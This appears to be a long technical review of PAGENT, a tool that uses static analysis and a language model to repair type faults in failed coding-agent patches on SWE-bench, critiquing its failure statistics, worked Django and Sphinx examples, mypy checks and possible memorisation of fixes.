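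| Category | Patches, from the counts | Share of 769 | Share in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error handling and edge cases | 344 | 44.7% | 34.84% |
| Code context and architecture | 253 | 32.9% | 47.74% |
| Types and data structures | 98 | 12.7% | 37.34% |
| Compatibility between versions | 42 | 5.5% | 8.52% |
| Use of existing helper functions | 23 | 3.0% | 14.66% |
| Performance | 3 | 0.4% | 30.33% |
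| Total | 763 | 99.2% | 173.43% |

The percentages in the text add up to 173%, so the categories must overlap, with an average of 1.7 labels per patch. The counts in the table add up to 763, or about one label per patch. Recording only each patch's main fault in the table and every fault in the text would not explain the difference, because then no percentage in the text could be lower than the corresponding share from the table, and the one for error handling is ten points lower. The performance figures are even harder to explain, since 30.33% would be about 233 patches and the table has 3.

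The section on PAGENT's evaluation gives another count of type failures, 762 patches, and equates it with 37.34% of all failures, although 762 is nearly the whole sample.

The repair experiment seems to be based on the larger share. The table lists 44 type failures for Agentless, Aider and AutoCodeRover combined, but the experiment used 127 from these three agents, which is 37% of the 342 patches they produced for the 114 issues. PAGENT fixed 29 of the 127.

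If the counts are right, types are a distant third among the causes of failure, and a perfect repair tool for them would leave 87% of these patches unfixed. If the percentages are right, types are a leading cause, but many of the affected patches also have another fault and would still fail after a type repair. Either way, type repair alone could probably fix well below 37% of the failures. In their case for PAGENT, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that type failures are not the most common kind but argue that they are promising because they tend to be local.

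Even the 13% is uncertain. The error-handling category includes oversimplified validation, so its 344 patches probably include some with missing `None` checks. The researchers also don't report how often two people would put the same patch in the same category.

The choice of issues also matters. These 769 patches are slightly less than half of the seven agents' failures on SWE-bench Lite. The rest are on issues that at least one other agent solved, and patches that have the right idea but lack one type conversion may well be more common among them.

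### Errors during the work and errors in the patch

An agent working on an issue runs code, reads the error messages and tries again. Chen, Ma and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Final Code*, studied this process in 3,977 runs by eight agents on SWE-bench Verified, using data from January 2025. They used a script to extract every Python error from the output the agents saw.

`TypeError` was the second most common error, with 992 occurrences, behind missing modules with 1,053. It appeared in 217 of the 500 tasks and affected all eight agents. `AttributeError`, which Python raises for expressions such as `None.upper()`, was third with 841. There were also 209 `KeyError`s and 93 `IndexError`s. Together, these four types make up just under a third of the errors among the 32 most common types.

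But errors made little difference to whether a run resolved its issue unless there were many of them. The agent resolved the issue in 54.6% of runs with at least one error and 54.4% of runs with none.

| Errors in the run | 0 | 1–2 | 3–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | Over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 54.4% | 58.6% | 54.9% | 52.1% | 37.2% | 28.0% | 22.6% |

A difficult issue is likely to cause both more errors and more failures, so the drop above ten errors doesn't show that errors make patches fail. The slight rise at one or two errors may occur because agents usually begin by reproducing the reported bug, and successfully reproducing a crash produces an error message.

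Agents generally recovered from type errors. Chen and colleagues counted 513 distinct `TypeError`s, of which 93 (18%) came up again in the same run. The figure was 34% for syntax errors and 50% for indentation errors. In one case, though, an agent hit the same `TypeError` 106 times.

Unlike a type error raised during a run, one that first appears after submission gives the agent no prompt to fix it. Chen and colleagues searched for errors that appeared during a run and then again in the tests after submission. `TypeError` was the most common of these, but they found only 10 cases, compared with 1,832 unresolved attempts. Agents therefore seldom submit a type error that they have already seen. Most of the type errors left in submitted patches are ones that the agent never triggered when it ran code, and a type checker can report some of these without running anything. For this reason, Chen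 and colleagues suggest using mypy while the agent is working, although an agent can also silence the report with an escape hatch.

In 1,521 of the 1,832 unresolved attempts (83%), the test log contained a parsing or runtime error and not just failed assertions. The study doesn't break these errors down by kind, so its data don't show how many unseen type errors reach the tests.

Such a breakdown would need careful reading, because a `TypeError` is not always caused by a mistake about types. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django issue about adding a new parameter to all database constraints. The models added it to the core classes but missed a subclass for PostgreSQL databases. Passing the parameter to that subclass raises a `TypeError`, because Python also uses this exception for unexpected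 arguments, but the fault is a missing edit. Conversely, the order quantity that becomes `"33"` is a type error that raises no exception, and it would appear in test results as a failed assertion.

### Failures sorted by stage

Jiang and colleagues tested three newer models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Each model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified three times with the same minimal agent software. Of the 900 attempts, 243 failed. Three researchers compared the failed patches with the reference patches, traced the runs and gave each failure one label for the earliest step that went decisively wrong.

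The researchers attributed 90 failures (37%) to the repair strategy or its logic, 71 (29%) to a misunderstanding of the issue and 17 (7%) to missed locations in the code. Only 4 came from trouble with tools. The other 61 arose in the final tests, which in 40 cases had rejected a patch that the researchers considered plausible and correct.

None of the labels refers to types, because a wrong type is usually a symptom of one of these earlier mistakes. But there are type faults among the examples. In one Django task, Claude stored a maximum length as text by writing `str(max_length)`. The resulting web page is the same, but the test expected an integer, and Jiang and colleagues classified the failure under overly strict tests. A repair layer could correct this kind of one-word conversion.

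Another example comes from astropy, a library for astronomers, which was converting half-precision numbers to double precision when it shouldn't have. Claude's patch converted everything except floating-point and complex numbers. That protected the half-precision numbers but also turned true/false values into floating-point numbers. The reference patch converts only integers. Here a short explicit list of types was right and the open-ended rule was wrong, the reverse of the scikit-learn case, so a repair tool can't simply treat hard-coded types as a warning sign. (The failing grade itself may not mean much. Chen and colleagues had earlier reported that all eight of their agents failed this task because SWE-bench could not collect its tests.)

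*Pairing Matters* (2026) also classifies failures by what went wrong in the process, sorting 1,100 unsuccessful runs into five groups. These separate breakdowns in the agent's environment from failures to locate the fault, validate the patch or write a correct one. A missing conversion and a completely mistaken algorithm would both count as a wrong or incomplete fix.

### Rejected pull requests

Benchmarks grade a patch by running tests, but in real projects maintainers also decide whether they want it. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests that five agents submitted to GitHub projects. Maintainers merged 71.5% of them, but only 64% of the bug fixes.

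The researchers sampled 600 rejected pull requests and could still read 562. Nobody had reviewed 228 of these, and 142 duplicated other work. In 133 cases the code itself was the reason for rejection: 99 failed the project's automatic checks, 19 were incorrect and 15 were incomplete. Type faults have no separate category, but they can be the known reason for rejection in at most those 133 cases, or 24% of the 562. The unreviewed pull requests may also contain type faults.

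Other counts vary with the method and the agent. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found signs of a technical failure in 126 of 353 rejections (36%) and no indication of the reason in a third. In *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), failed tests were the reason for 50 of 91 unmerged fixes by OpenAI's Codex agent. For GitHub Copilot, the most common reason was that another pull request had already resolved the issue (47 of 148).

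Type faults could also slip into the patches that maintainers accept. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, all in Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely. This suggests that merged agent code doesn't contain many more undetected type errors than merged human code, although the comparison covers bugs of every kind.

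### A direct count in November 2026

In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) included type errors in their classification of 87 kinds of problem. To build it, they searched GitHub for commit messages in which developers blamed an AI tool for the problem they were fixing, and confirmed 230 such commits. They also collected conversations in which ChatGPT had apologised for a mistake, found 453 exchanges with a visible error in the code, and interviewed 20 people who regularly program with AI tools.

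| Kind of problem | Commits | Conversations | Interviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type error | 7 | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| Data modelling, parsing and handling | 26 | 47 | 4 | 77 |
| Missing handling of edge cases | 13 | 25 | 6 | 44 |
| Inadequate error handling or defensive checks | 12 | 1 | 0 | 13 |

The whole collection has roughly 810 instances, so type errors make up about 2.5%. All four rows together come to 154, or 19%.

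The higher figure is an overestimate because the data-handling row includes errors that don't involve a wrong type, such as a checksum that Copilot made up and text patterns that were too narrow. Only 15 of the row's 77 instances concern indexing, data dimensions, or mismatched input and output formats.

The lower figure is too low, because Tufano and colleagues place type errors among the faults that a compiler or checker reports, and put some run-time errors elsewhere. In one conversation, a developer's program had stopped because `firstBatch.items` was "not iterable", a `TypeError` in JavaScript. ChatGPT proposed checking that `items` existed and was an array. The fault fits the definition of missing validation, and the researchers counted it as an unhandled edge case. They advise developers to check whether AI-generated code assumes ideal input and whether it handles missing, null or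 malformed data.

The method also misses errors that are caught before a commit, because they never appear in a commit message. Many of the interviewees said that they relied on linters, type checkers or automatic checks before committing. The commits date from 2022 to October 2025 and the conversations are all with ChatGPT, so much of the code comes from older assistants rather than current agents. The labels are also hard to apply consistently. Two researchers labelling the same commit agreed on at least one detailed label in only 44% of cases before they discussed their differences.

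A classification based on what static analysis can detect would be more useful for judging repair tools. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) classifies faults that span several files this way, where each edit looks correct but the edits don't fit together. It defines eight kinds of fault, each with a formal rule that a tool can check without running the program. One rule requires every name used in a file to be defined somewhere in the repository. To check this, the tool needs a map of imports and definitions, and for some names it also needs type information.

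The programming language also affects how often type errors appear and at what stage. *LLVM-Bench* (2026) tests models on issues in LLVM, a compiler project written mainly in C++. Of the incorrect patches, 36% applied cleanly, and at most half of those compiled. Type errors can cause a C++ build to fail, but the benchmark doesn't separate them from other causes. Python has no equivalent compile-time check, so an agent can submit the same kind of mistake without any tool flagging it.

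## How the PAGENT repair layer of June 2025 works

PAGENT, which Xue and colleagues published on 21 June 2025, looks for type mistakes after the agent has finished. It takes the agent's patch, infers the types of the values in it, and has a language model rewrite the patch to match those types. None of its stages runs the project's tests. Some stages compute facts from the code and others rely on a language model's guesses, and a mistake at one stage carries over to the next.

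### Local faults, scattered evidence

Xue and colleagues chose type faults because they expected them to be easier to repair than misunderstandings of a project's architecture. Correcting an architectural mistake may require a model to understand the design of a whole system. A type fault often results from a single improper conversion, misused data structure or missing check. Type faults also follow recognisable patterns, so they argued that static analysis could deal with them systematically.

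The evidence needed for the repair may be spread more widely than the fault. As Xue and colleagues point out, one module can create a variable as a pandas table and another can transform it before the patched code uses it. PAGENT therefore analyses the whole repository, not only the files the patch changes. This weakens the contrast with architectural faults, because determining a value's type can mean following it through several classes, as in the Django issue that the paper uses as its worked example.

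### Django issue 14534

On a web page, a checkbox can have an id, and its label can refer to that id so that a click on the label ticks the box. Django creates a `BoundWidget` object for each choice in a list of checkboxes, and the object's `id_for_label` property should return the id that the label needs. Rief (2021) reported in the ticket *BoundWidget.id_for_label ignores id set by ChoiceWidget.options* that it sometimes returned the wrong one. The old code assembled the id from the name of the field and the position of the choice:

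```python
return 'id_%s_%s' % (self.data['name'], self.data['index'])
```

This matches Django's default ids, but developers can change their format with the `auto_id` setting. With the format `"form1_%s"`, the first checkbox of a field named `languages` gets the id `form1_languages_0`. The property still returned `id_languages_0`, which no element on the page has. Rief proposed returning the correct id, which was already available as `self.data['attrs']['id']`. Django merged a fix seven weeks later in pull request 14534, which gave the benchmark task its number.

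The old line correctly returns text, so it contains no type error. Types matter only for the repair. Django's form widget code gives ids to checkboxes but not to the options in a drop-down list, so Rief's line would raise a `KeyError` for those options.

PAGENT started from a failed patch for this issue by the agent Aider.

| Stage | Input | Output | In issue 14534 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and syntax checks | The agent's diff | A diff that is well formed and parses | A small change to `boundfield.py` |
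| Syntax-tree search | The repository's Python files | Places that set or use the patch's variables | Five variables to track |
| Literals and constructors | The assignments found | First types for some variables | No type from the assignment to `self.data` |
| Reaching definitions | Control flow graphs of the changed functions | Definitions that can hold at each point | Reportedly, that `attrs` carries widget ids |
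| Type inference by a model | Code that shows how the variables are used | A suggested type for each variable | `attrs` is a dictionary that may lack `id` |
| Rewriting by a model | The patch, the types and the surrounding code | A new diff | `attrs.get('id')` |
| mypy | The annotations in the new patch | Reports of inconsistent types | Not reported |

### Checking the diff

PAGENT first checks that the patch is a valid diff, with proper headers, file paths and hunk markers. A hunk is one block of changes. The marker in Aider's patch, `@@ -227,7 +227,7 @@`, means that the hunk covers seven lines starting at line 227, both before and after the change. Most of those lines are usually unchanged and show where the edit belongs. PAGENT then collects the added lines from each file, joins them into blocks and runs Python's parser on them.

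This stage is deterministic. It rejects malformed diffs early so that PAGENT doesn't analyse the repository for a patch that can't be applied. The check shows only that a patch is well formed, so a well-formed patch that edits the wrong function also passes.

The syntax check could also reject good patches. If a patch adds an `else:` branch to an existing `if`, the added lines don't parse on their own because the `if` is missing. Applying the patch and parsing the whole file would avoid this problem. Xue and colleagues write that PAGENT reassembles the lines into "coherent code blocks", but they don't explain how, or what happens to a patch that fails the check.

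### Searching for the variables

PAGENT next parses the repository's files into syntax trees and looks for places that define, assign or use the variables in the patch. For the Django issue, it searched more than 300 files in the test directory, including tests of forms and templates. In `boundfield.py` it found five variables: `self`, `self.data`, `self.data['name']`, `self.data['index']` and `self.data['attrs']`.

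PAGENT gets its first types from simple rules. For example, `x` is an integer after `x = 5` and a list after `x = list()`, and `y` is a dictionary after `y = dict()`. For longer expressions, PAGENT tracks the type where it can. These results are reliable for the assignment they come from, but another assignment elsewhere may give the same variable a different type.

The rules don't help with `self.data`. In Django's *boundfield.py*, the object receives it as a parameter:

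```python
def __init__(self, parent_widget, data, renderer):
    self.data = data
```

There is no literal, constructor or annotation here to reveal the type. The dictionary comes from a method in another file, which works like this in simplified form:

```python
def create_option(self, name, index, subindex, attrs):
    if subindex is None:
        index = str(index)
    else:
        index = f"{index}_{subindex}"
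    option_attrs = {}
    if self.option_inherits_attrs:
        option_attrs = self.build_attrs(self.attrs, attrs)
    if "id" in option_attrs:
        new_id = self.id_for_label(option_attrs["id"], index)
        option_attrs["id"] = new_id
    return {"index": index, "attrs": option_attrs, "name": name}
```

Whether the result contains an id depends on an inherited attribute. `Select`, Django's class for drop-down lists, inherits `create_option` from a more general class but sets `option_inherits_attrs` to `False`. For a drop-down list, `option_attrs` therefore starts as an empty dictionary and never gets an id. To discover this, an analysis has to look up the attribute in every class that `self` might belong to. Xue and colleagues do not describe such a step. An analysis that looked only at checkboxes with Django's default settings could conclude that the id is always present and that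 Rief's line is safe.

A search by name can also confuse unrelated variables. `boundfield.py` contains a second class, `BoundField`, whose `self.data` holds the data a user submitted in the form, or `None` if the user submitted nothing. A tool that treated the two as one variable would infer that `self.data` can also be `None` in `BoundWidget`, and the rewriting model might then add an unnecessary check for `None`. The paper does not explain how PAGENT distinguishes variables with the same name.

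Other types depend on what happens while the program runs. Each widget class sets its `input_type` to a string such as `"radio"` or `"select"`, and the full version of `create_option` copies this value into the dictionary. But a Django class for fields made up of several inputs can overwrite the `input_type` of its parts while rendering the page, using a value from attributes that the application supplies. This value is normally a string too, but the literals in the class definitions don't guarantee it.

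Some attributes don't appear in the class definition because a Python class can define a method named `__getattr__` that produces them when they are accessed. mypy's *Common issues and solutions* suggests giving these attributes the type `Any`, which is not a precise type. PAGENT has to leave these types to its language model.

### Following definitions through a function

For each function that the patch affects, PAGENT builds a control flow graph and computes the reaching definitions, which are the assignments that can still be in force at each point. But `id_for_label` contains only a `return` statement, so it has no assignments of its own. The relevant assignments are in `__init__` and `create_option`.

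Xue and colleagues say the graph traces a path from `BoundField.subwidgets`, which creates the `BoundWidget` objects, to `id_for_label`, and shows that `attrs` contains the widgets' ids. But the graph of a single function can't show this. That would require following values between functions, through calls and object attributes, and the paper describes no method for doing so. PAGENT may have such a method, or the language model may have made the connection from the code it was shown.

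Inside `create_option`, reaching definitions would determine one of the five types. The caller may pass `index` as a number, but both branches of the first `if` replace it with text, so `self.data['index']` is text. It is harder to determine whether the id is present, because the standard analysis tracks variables, not dictionary keys, and the line that sets `option_attrs["id"]` changes the dictionary without assigning a new value to `option_attrs`. PAGENT may treat each key as a separate variable, since its list of variables includes lookups such as `self.data['attrs']`. Even then, it would need to detect that `option_attrs["id"]` in one file and `self.data['attrs']['id']` in another refer to the same value.

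If the analysis misses a definition, the list of possible types will be too short. This error can be hard to notice later because the next stage treats the list as complete.

### Asking a language model for the remaining types

PAGENT uses a language model to infer types that static analysis can't determine, especially those of complex data structures and a project's own classes. It first selects the code most relevant to types, such as assignments, function signatures and method calls. It then passes this code to the model, which suggests a type for each variable based on how the code uses it.

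In the Django issue, PAGENT inferred that `self.data['name']` is a string and that `self.data['index']` is probably some kind of positional identifier. It also inferred that `self.data['attrs']` is a dictionary in which the id is optional. This last inference is the important one, and it is correct. The model had a good clue available in `BoundField.subwidgets`, which starts the attributes off like this:

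```python
attrs = {"id": id_} if id_ else {}
```

The inference is still a guess, because the model does not prove that the dictionary in this line is related to the one in `self.data`. A careful reader would make the same guess, but a similar one could be wrong elsewhere in the same object. For example, "positional identifier" suggests an integer, but `index` is a string. For a choice inside a group, it looks like `"1_0"`, meaning the first choice in the second entry of the list. If a different patch had to compare positions, the rewriting model might convert `index` to an integer to be safe. Python allows underscores in numbers, so `int("1_0")` returns 10 without an error, and the program would mistake this choice for the one at position 10 in the main list.

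In this example, static analysis of `create_option` would have given the right answer and the model the wrong one. Xue and colleagues do not specify which answer PAGENT would use. They say in the abstract that the model refines the types that static analysis has inferred, which suggests that it can override them. But in their account of the inference stage, they say the model is used where static analysis is insufficient, which suggests that it only fills gaps.

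Letting the language model overrule the static analysis can replace a computed fact with a plausible mistake, but if the static analysis takes precedence, a match with the wrong `self.data` can override a sensible reading of the code. The two could also disagree because each is partly right, for example when a value is a list in one module and a dictionary in another. PyTER, the 2022 repair tool, at least had a stated rule for choosing among several types, which was to take the one the program used most often.

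### Rewriting the patch

A language model then writes the new patch, using the inferred types and the surrounding code. Its prompt puts great weight on the format of the diff, because a missing header or line prefix can make a correct repair impossible to apply. For the Django issue, the model took into account that the id might be absent and that the property could therefore return either a string or `None`. It wrote this line:

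```python
return self.data['attrs'].get('id')  # type: Optional[str]
```

Apart from the comment and the style of the quotation marks, this is the line that Django uses in version 5.2.5. It is a good repair, but the types alone don't lead to it. Here are four possible lines and what each returns for the first choice in a form with the id format `"form1_%s"`:

| Returned expression | Checkbox | Option in a drop-down list |
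|---|---|---|
| The old formula | `id_languages_0`, which is wrong | `id_languages_0`, which does not exist |
| `attrs['id']` | `form1_languages_0` | `KeyError` |
| `attrs.get('id')` | `form1_languages_0` | `None` |
| `attrs.get('id', old formula)` | `form1_languages_0` | `id_languages_0`, which does not exist |

Knowing that the id is optional rules out only the second line. In terms of types, the fourth even looks safer than the third, because it always returns text. Aider's failed patch may have been of this kind. The old line used `name` and `index` but not `attrs`. A patch that kept the old formula as a fallback would contain all three, and all three are among PAGENT's five variables.

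Preferring `attrs.get('id')` meant assuming that a choice without an id should give its label no id either, which is a judgement about what the property is for. The model may have inferred this from the code, or it may have memorized the corrected line, which had been public since August 2021.

Xue and colleagues describe PAGENT's input as the candidate patch and don't mention the issue text. If the rewriting model doesn't see the issue, it has to infer the purpose of the change from the failed patch. That might be enough for Aider's patch, but if a patch is based on a misreading of the issue, the model would receive the same misreading along with the correct types.

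### What mypy can check

The last stage runs mypy to check whether the type annotations in the new patch are consistent. It can check little in Django's code, because `id_for_label` has no annotations and mypy skips unannotated functions by default.

The comment that PAGENT added doesn't change this. Comments that start with `# type:` are an older annotation syntax that mypy's *Annotation issues at runtime* describes as deprecated. They can give a variable's type on an assignment or a function's types on its definition, but they aren't valid on a `return` statement. When mypy reads a file, it has Python's parser process these comments, and in that mode the parser treats a misplaced one as a syntax error. An ordinary mypy run should therefore have reported an error on PAGENT's line. Python ignores the comment when it runs the program, so the repair still works, but the example leaves it unclear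 whether a mypy error can stop a patch.

Moving the annotation to the right place would make mypy check the function, with hardly any benefit:

```python
class BoundWidget:
    def __init__(self, parent_widget, data, renderer):
        self.data = data

    @property
    def id_for_label(self) -> int:             # wrong: it returns text or None
        return self.data["attrs"].get("id")    # mypy reports nothing
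```

Because `__init__` has no annotations, `self.data` has the type `Any`, and so does everything the program looks up in it. mypy's documentation lists this among the common reasons mypy reports no errors in obviously wrong code. All four lines in the table above would also pass, including the one that raises a `KeyError`.

Stricter settings only partly solve the problem. One option makes mypy check the bodies of unannotated functions, but `data` remains an `Any` there. Strict mode requires annotations on every function, and mypy's *Getting started* warns that it is probably too aggressive for a large existing codebase. In Django, it would report so many errors in old code that any errors in the patch would be hard to find. A repair layer could instead use mypy's `reveal_type`, which displays the type mypy has inferred for an expression. If that type is `Any`, the absence of errors is not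 evidence that the expression is used correctly. Xue and colleagues don't mention such a test or report which settings they used.

Annotations from the language model create a further difficulty, because mypy takes them as given. Suppose the model has wrongly decided that `index` is an integer and writes:

```python
position: int = self.data["index"]
next_position = position + 1
```

mypy accepts both lines, but at run time `position` is text and the second line raises a `TypeError`. In this way a wrong guess from the inference stage can pass through the checker with an annotation that makes it look verified.

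### When to leave a patch alone

The paper doesn't name the language model that infers the types or the one that rewrites the patch, and it doesn't reproduce their prompts. It also doesn't specify what PAGENT does when mypy reports an error. PAGENT might return the error to the model, as Bharti and colleagues do in their annotation loop, or try another candidate, as PyTy does. Or it might discard the rewrite and keep the agent's original patch. These choices affect the cost of running the layer and the number of bad repairs it lets through.

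Xue and colleagues also do not describe any condition under which PAGENT returns a patch unchanged. Every stage leads to the rewriting model. This matters little when all the patches are known failures, as they were in the experiment, but a layer in ordinary use would also receive correct patches, with no indication of which ones were correct. If an agent had submitted `attrs.get('id')` and PAGENT had wrongly inferred that the id is always present, the rewriting model might have simplified the line to `attrs['id']` and broken every drop-down list that uses the property.

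One cautious policy would rewrite a patch only when static analysis finds a definite type conflict. This would protect many correct patches from needless changes, but it would also have prevented the repair of issue 14534, where the checker could not determine the types of `self.data` and the useful inference came from the language model.

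## What PAGENT's results show about repair after the fact

PAGENT repaired 29 of 127 failed patches (22.8%), which raised three agents' scores on SWE-bench Lite by about three percentage points each. The other four agents gained nothing. Xue and colleagues tested PAGENT only on patches they already knew were wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how often it breaks a working patch. That rate matters more for a strong agent, because more of its patches are already correct and could be broken.

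### The scores before and after

The paper gives each agent's original score twice, once in its list of agents and once with the results:

| Agent | Score in the list | Score in the results | Score with PAGENT | Extra issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeRover | 30.7% | 31.3% | 34.0% | 8 |
| Agentless | 27.3% | 27.3% | 30.7% | 10 |
| Moatless, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 0 |
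| Aider | 26.3% | 26.7% | 30.3% | 11 |
| Moatless, GPT-4o | 24.7% | 13.7% | 13.7% | 0 |
| AppMap Navie | 21.7% | 14.7% | 14.7% | 0 |
| SWE-agent | 11.7% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 0 |

For Moatless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two baselines differ by 45 issues, four times PAGENT's largest gain. The discrepancy also affects which agents rank highest. Xue and colleagues describe the three agents that improved as the top performers, but Aider is fourth in the list, behind Moatless. Agentless has the same score in both places, so its figures are the safest to use in calculations.

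It isn't clear whether PAGENT ran on all seven agents' patches. The abstract mentions only the top three, but the evaluation section describes a run on type failures from all seven, with repairs for three. By the lowest count in the paper, the other four agents had 54 type failures, so at the same success rate PAGENT should have repaired about 12 of them. The gain of zero for each of these four agents may mean that nobody ran PAGENT on their patches. Either way, the results don't support the paper's suggestion that PAGENT works regardless of the underlying model, since all three agents that improved use GPT-4o.

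The paper's conclusion gives the success rate as 9.37% instead of 22.83%. For 29 repairs, that implies about 310 patches. If type failures were 37.34% of all 798 patches, as the text says, there would be 298 of them, and 29 repairs would be 9.73%. The 9.37% may therefore be the rate for all seven agents with two digits swapped.

### Repaired and unrepaired issues

The 29 repaired patches belong to 18 issues. Xue and colleagues report that PAGENT fixed three issues across the models. If this means all three agents, it fixed another five issues for two agents and ten for only one. By their percentages, 8 of the 18 issues involve complex data structures, 5 involve missing validation and 4 involve basic conversions, which leaves one unaccounted for.

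Some of these are type problems only in a loose sense. Django issue 12589 concerns an ambiguous grouping clause in a database query, and sympy issue 14317 concerns the order of a polynomial's terms in typeset output.

Xue and colleagues report that the most common obstacle among the unrepaired patches was a dependence on the project's architecture. Their example is Django issue 14155. Django's `ResolverMatch` object records which function will handle a web request. When this was a partial function, meaning one with some of its arguments already filled in, the object's printed description didn't show which function was inside. PAGENT detected that partial functions needed special handling but didn't produce a working fix, which Xue and colleagues attribute to interactions across several modules.

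However, the edit itself was small. According to the SWE-bench website, Lite excludes issues whose reference patch changes more than one file or has more than three hunks. Django's fix checks whether the function is a partial one and, if so, prints it in full. PAGENT had apparently found the relevant type but still lacked the intent, which here was what the description should show.

A second obstacle was the need for specialist knowledge. Sympy issue 13437 concerns the Bell numbers, which count the ways of dividing a set into groups. When asked for their limit, sympy returned the unevaluated expression `bell(oo)`, where `oo` is its symbol for infinity, instead of the correct answer, infinity. Xue and colleagues write that PAGENT identified a type inconsistency but didn't implement the right mathematical rule. Type inference can't supply that rule, because the rule depends on how the Bell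 numbers grow.

PAGENT also had trouble when the right conversion depended on several conditions, as in the scikit-learn issue about pandas columns.

### Sphinx issue 7738

Xue and colleagues print two complete repairs. One is the Django line for `id_for_label`. The other is for issue 7738 in Sphinx, a program that generates documentation from source code.

In the markup that Sphinx reads, an underscore at the end of a word marks a link. An extension called napoleon therefore put a backslash before the last underscore in names such as `arg_`. Sphinx used to strip surplus backslashes at a later step. A contributor, jakobandersen (2019), in *Keep all backslashes in domain directives*, proposed to stop this, and the release notes for Sphinx 3.0 list the change along with a new setting, `strip_signature_backslash`, that restores the old behaviour. But napoleon went on adding its backslash, which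 now showed up in the output. In simplified form, the two patches decide like this whether to add it:

```python
# Agentless: fails
add_backslash = name.endswith('_') and not name.endswith(r'\_')

# PAGENT: passes
stripped_later = getattr(self._config, 'strip_signature_backslash', False)
add_backslash = name.endswith('_') and stripped_later
```

Agentless's patch has no effect on `arg_`. The name ends in an underscore and doesn't yet contain a backslash, so the code still adds one. PAGENT's patch adds the backslash only if Sphinx will strip it later. Its full condition, including the default value `False`, is identical to the one in the released Sphinx source.

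This repair has almost nothing to do with types. The function's signature already declared that it takes and returns a string, and both patches conform to that. The bug was in the condition for adding a character. Only the `getattr` call comes close to a type question. napoleon can run with its own small configuration object, which may lack Sphinx's general settings, and calling `getattr` with a default avoids an `AttributeError` when it does. This validation is sensible, but it guards the new lookup rather than fixing the original bug.

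The issue would fit better under the paper's categories of project context or existing helper functions. Its inclusion among the type failures suggests that the type category was broad and that some of PAGENT's success came from the language model's general ability to fix code.

### Did the model remember the fixes?

Both printed repairs match the projects' released code, and those fixes were years old when the experiment began in October 2024. Sphinx (2020) lists the change for trailing underscores under version 3.1.0, released on 8 June 2020, and Django merged its fix in 2021. Both fixes were probably in the training data of any model that Xue and colleagues could have used.

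For Django, the match is weak evidence of memorisation, because the merged line differs by only one method call from the line Rief proposed in the ticket, and there are few other natural ways to write it. Even if PAGENT's model wasn't given the issue text, Aider was, and the model may have got part of the answer from Aider's failed patch.

Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) found in *SWE-Bench+* that 18 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite have the solution in the issue description or discussion. PAGENT's three authors all worked on that paper too, yet PAGENT's evaluation doesn't report separate results for those issues.

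For Sphinx, the match is more suspicious, because nothing in Agentless's patch points to `strip_signature_backslash`. The model could have copied the setting's use from elsewhere in the repository if it saw the code for another extension, autodoc. In jakobandersen's change, two places in autodoc already added backslashes only when the setting was on. But the paper describes a search that starts from the variables in the patch, and those don't lead to autodoc. The paper also doesn't list the code that the model received, so an outsider can't tell whether the model found the setting in the repository.

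Other studies make memorisation plausible. OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the identifier of a Django task, and the model reproduced the new validation pattern for usernames and the exact line numbers of the change. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% for outside material. Contamination also seems to inflate scores more on harder bugs. When *BenchChecker* excluded contaminated tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the scores of the ten best submissions fell by more than 20% on bugs that take a person one to four hours to fix, but by less than 10% on quicker ones. PAGENT worked only on issues that seven agents had failed to resolve.

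Agentless also used GPT-4o but submitted a useless patch for the Sphinx bug, which counts against memorisation. This isn't decisive, because whether a model recalls a fix depends on the prompt, so OpenAI's probe allowed 15 turns of varied prompts for each task.

Researchers have since developed several tests for this. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reveals an issue to a model piece by piece, without the repository, and checks whether the model gives details that the prompt didn't contain. If PAGENT's model named `strip_signature_backslash` in that test, it would settle the Sphinx case. *Cross-Context Verification* compares answers from separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised solution stays the same while a reasoned one varies. *SWE Atlas* (2026) measures how similar passing patches are to the reference patches, and found them too different for verbatim recall. Neither comparison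 would help much with one-line repairs, which often match even when the model hasn't memorised them.

Running PAGENT again without the inferred types would be more informative. Oh and Oh ran a similar test on PyTER in 2022, and the number of correct fixes fell by about half. Xue and colleagues report no such test, so their results don't show how much the static analysis and the model each contributed.

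### What a second attempt would have achieved

A repair layer gives a language model another attempt at the issue, and that attempt can succeed even without type information, because models don't give the same answer every time. An experiment would have to compare PAGENT with a plain request to revise the failed patch, using the same model and the same number of attempts, to show that type information helps. The paper has no such comparison and doesn't report how many attempts PAGENT made per patch.

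PAGENT was tested on 114 hard issues that all seven agents had failed to solve, so running one of the agents again would probably have solved few of them. Repairing 18 (16%) is therefore a better result than the same rate would be on a random sample of failures.

On the other hand, the experiment made the task easier, because the researchers had already used the reference patches to pick out the type failures. In ordinary use, a repair layer has to identify type faults without a reference patch. The 29 repairs are 8.5% of all 342 patches that the three agents produced for the 114 issues.

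A few of the repairs may also be wrong, because a patch only had to pass the benchmark's tests to count as a repair. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, and those files may not cover everything a patch affects. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the passing patches, on average, were incorrect. At that rate, about two of PAGENT's 29 repairs would be incorrect.

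### When the layer does more harm than good

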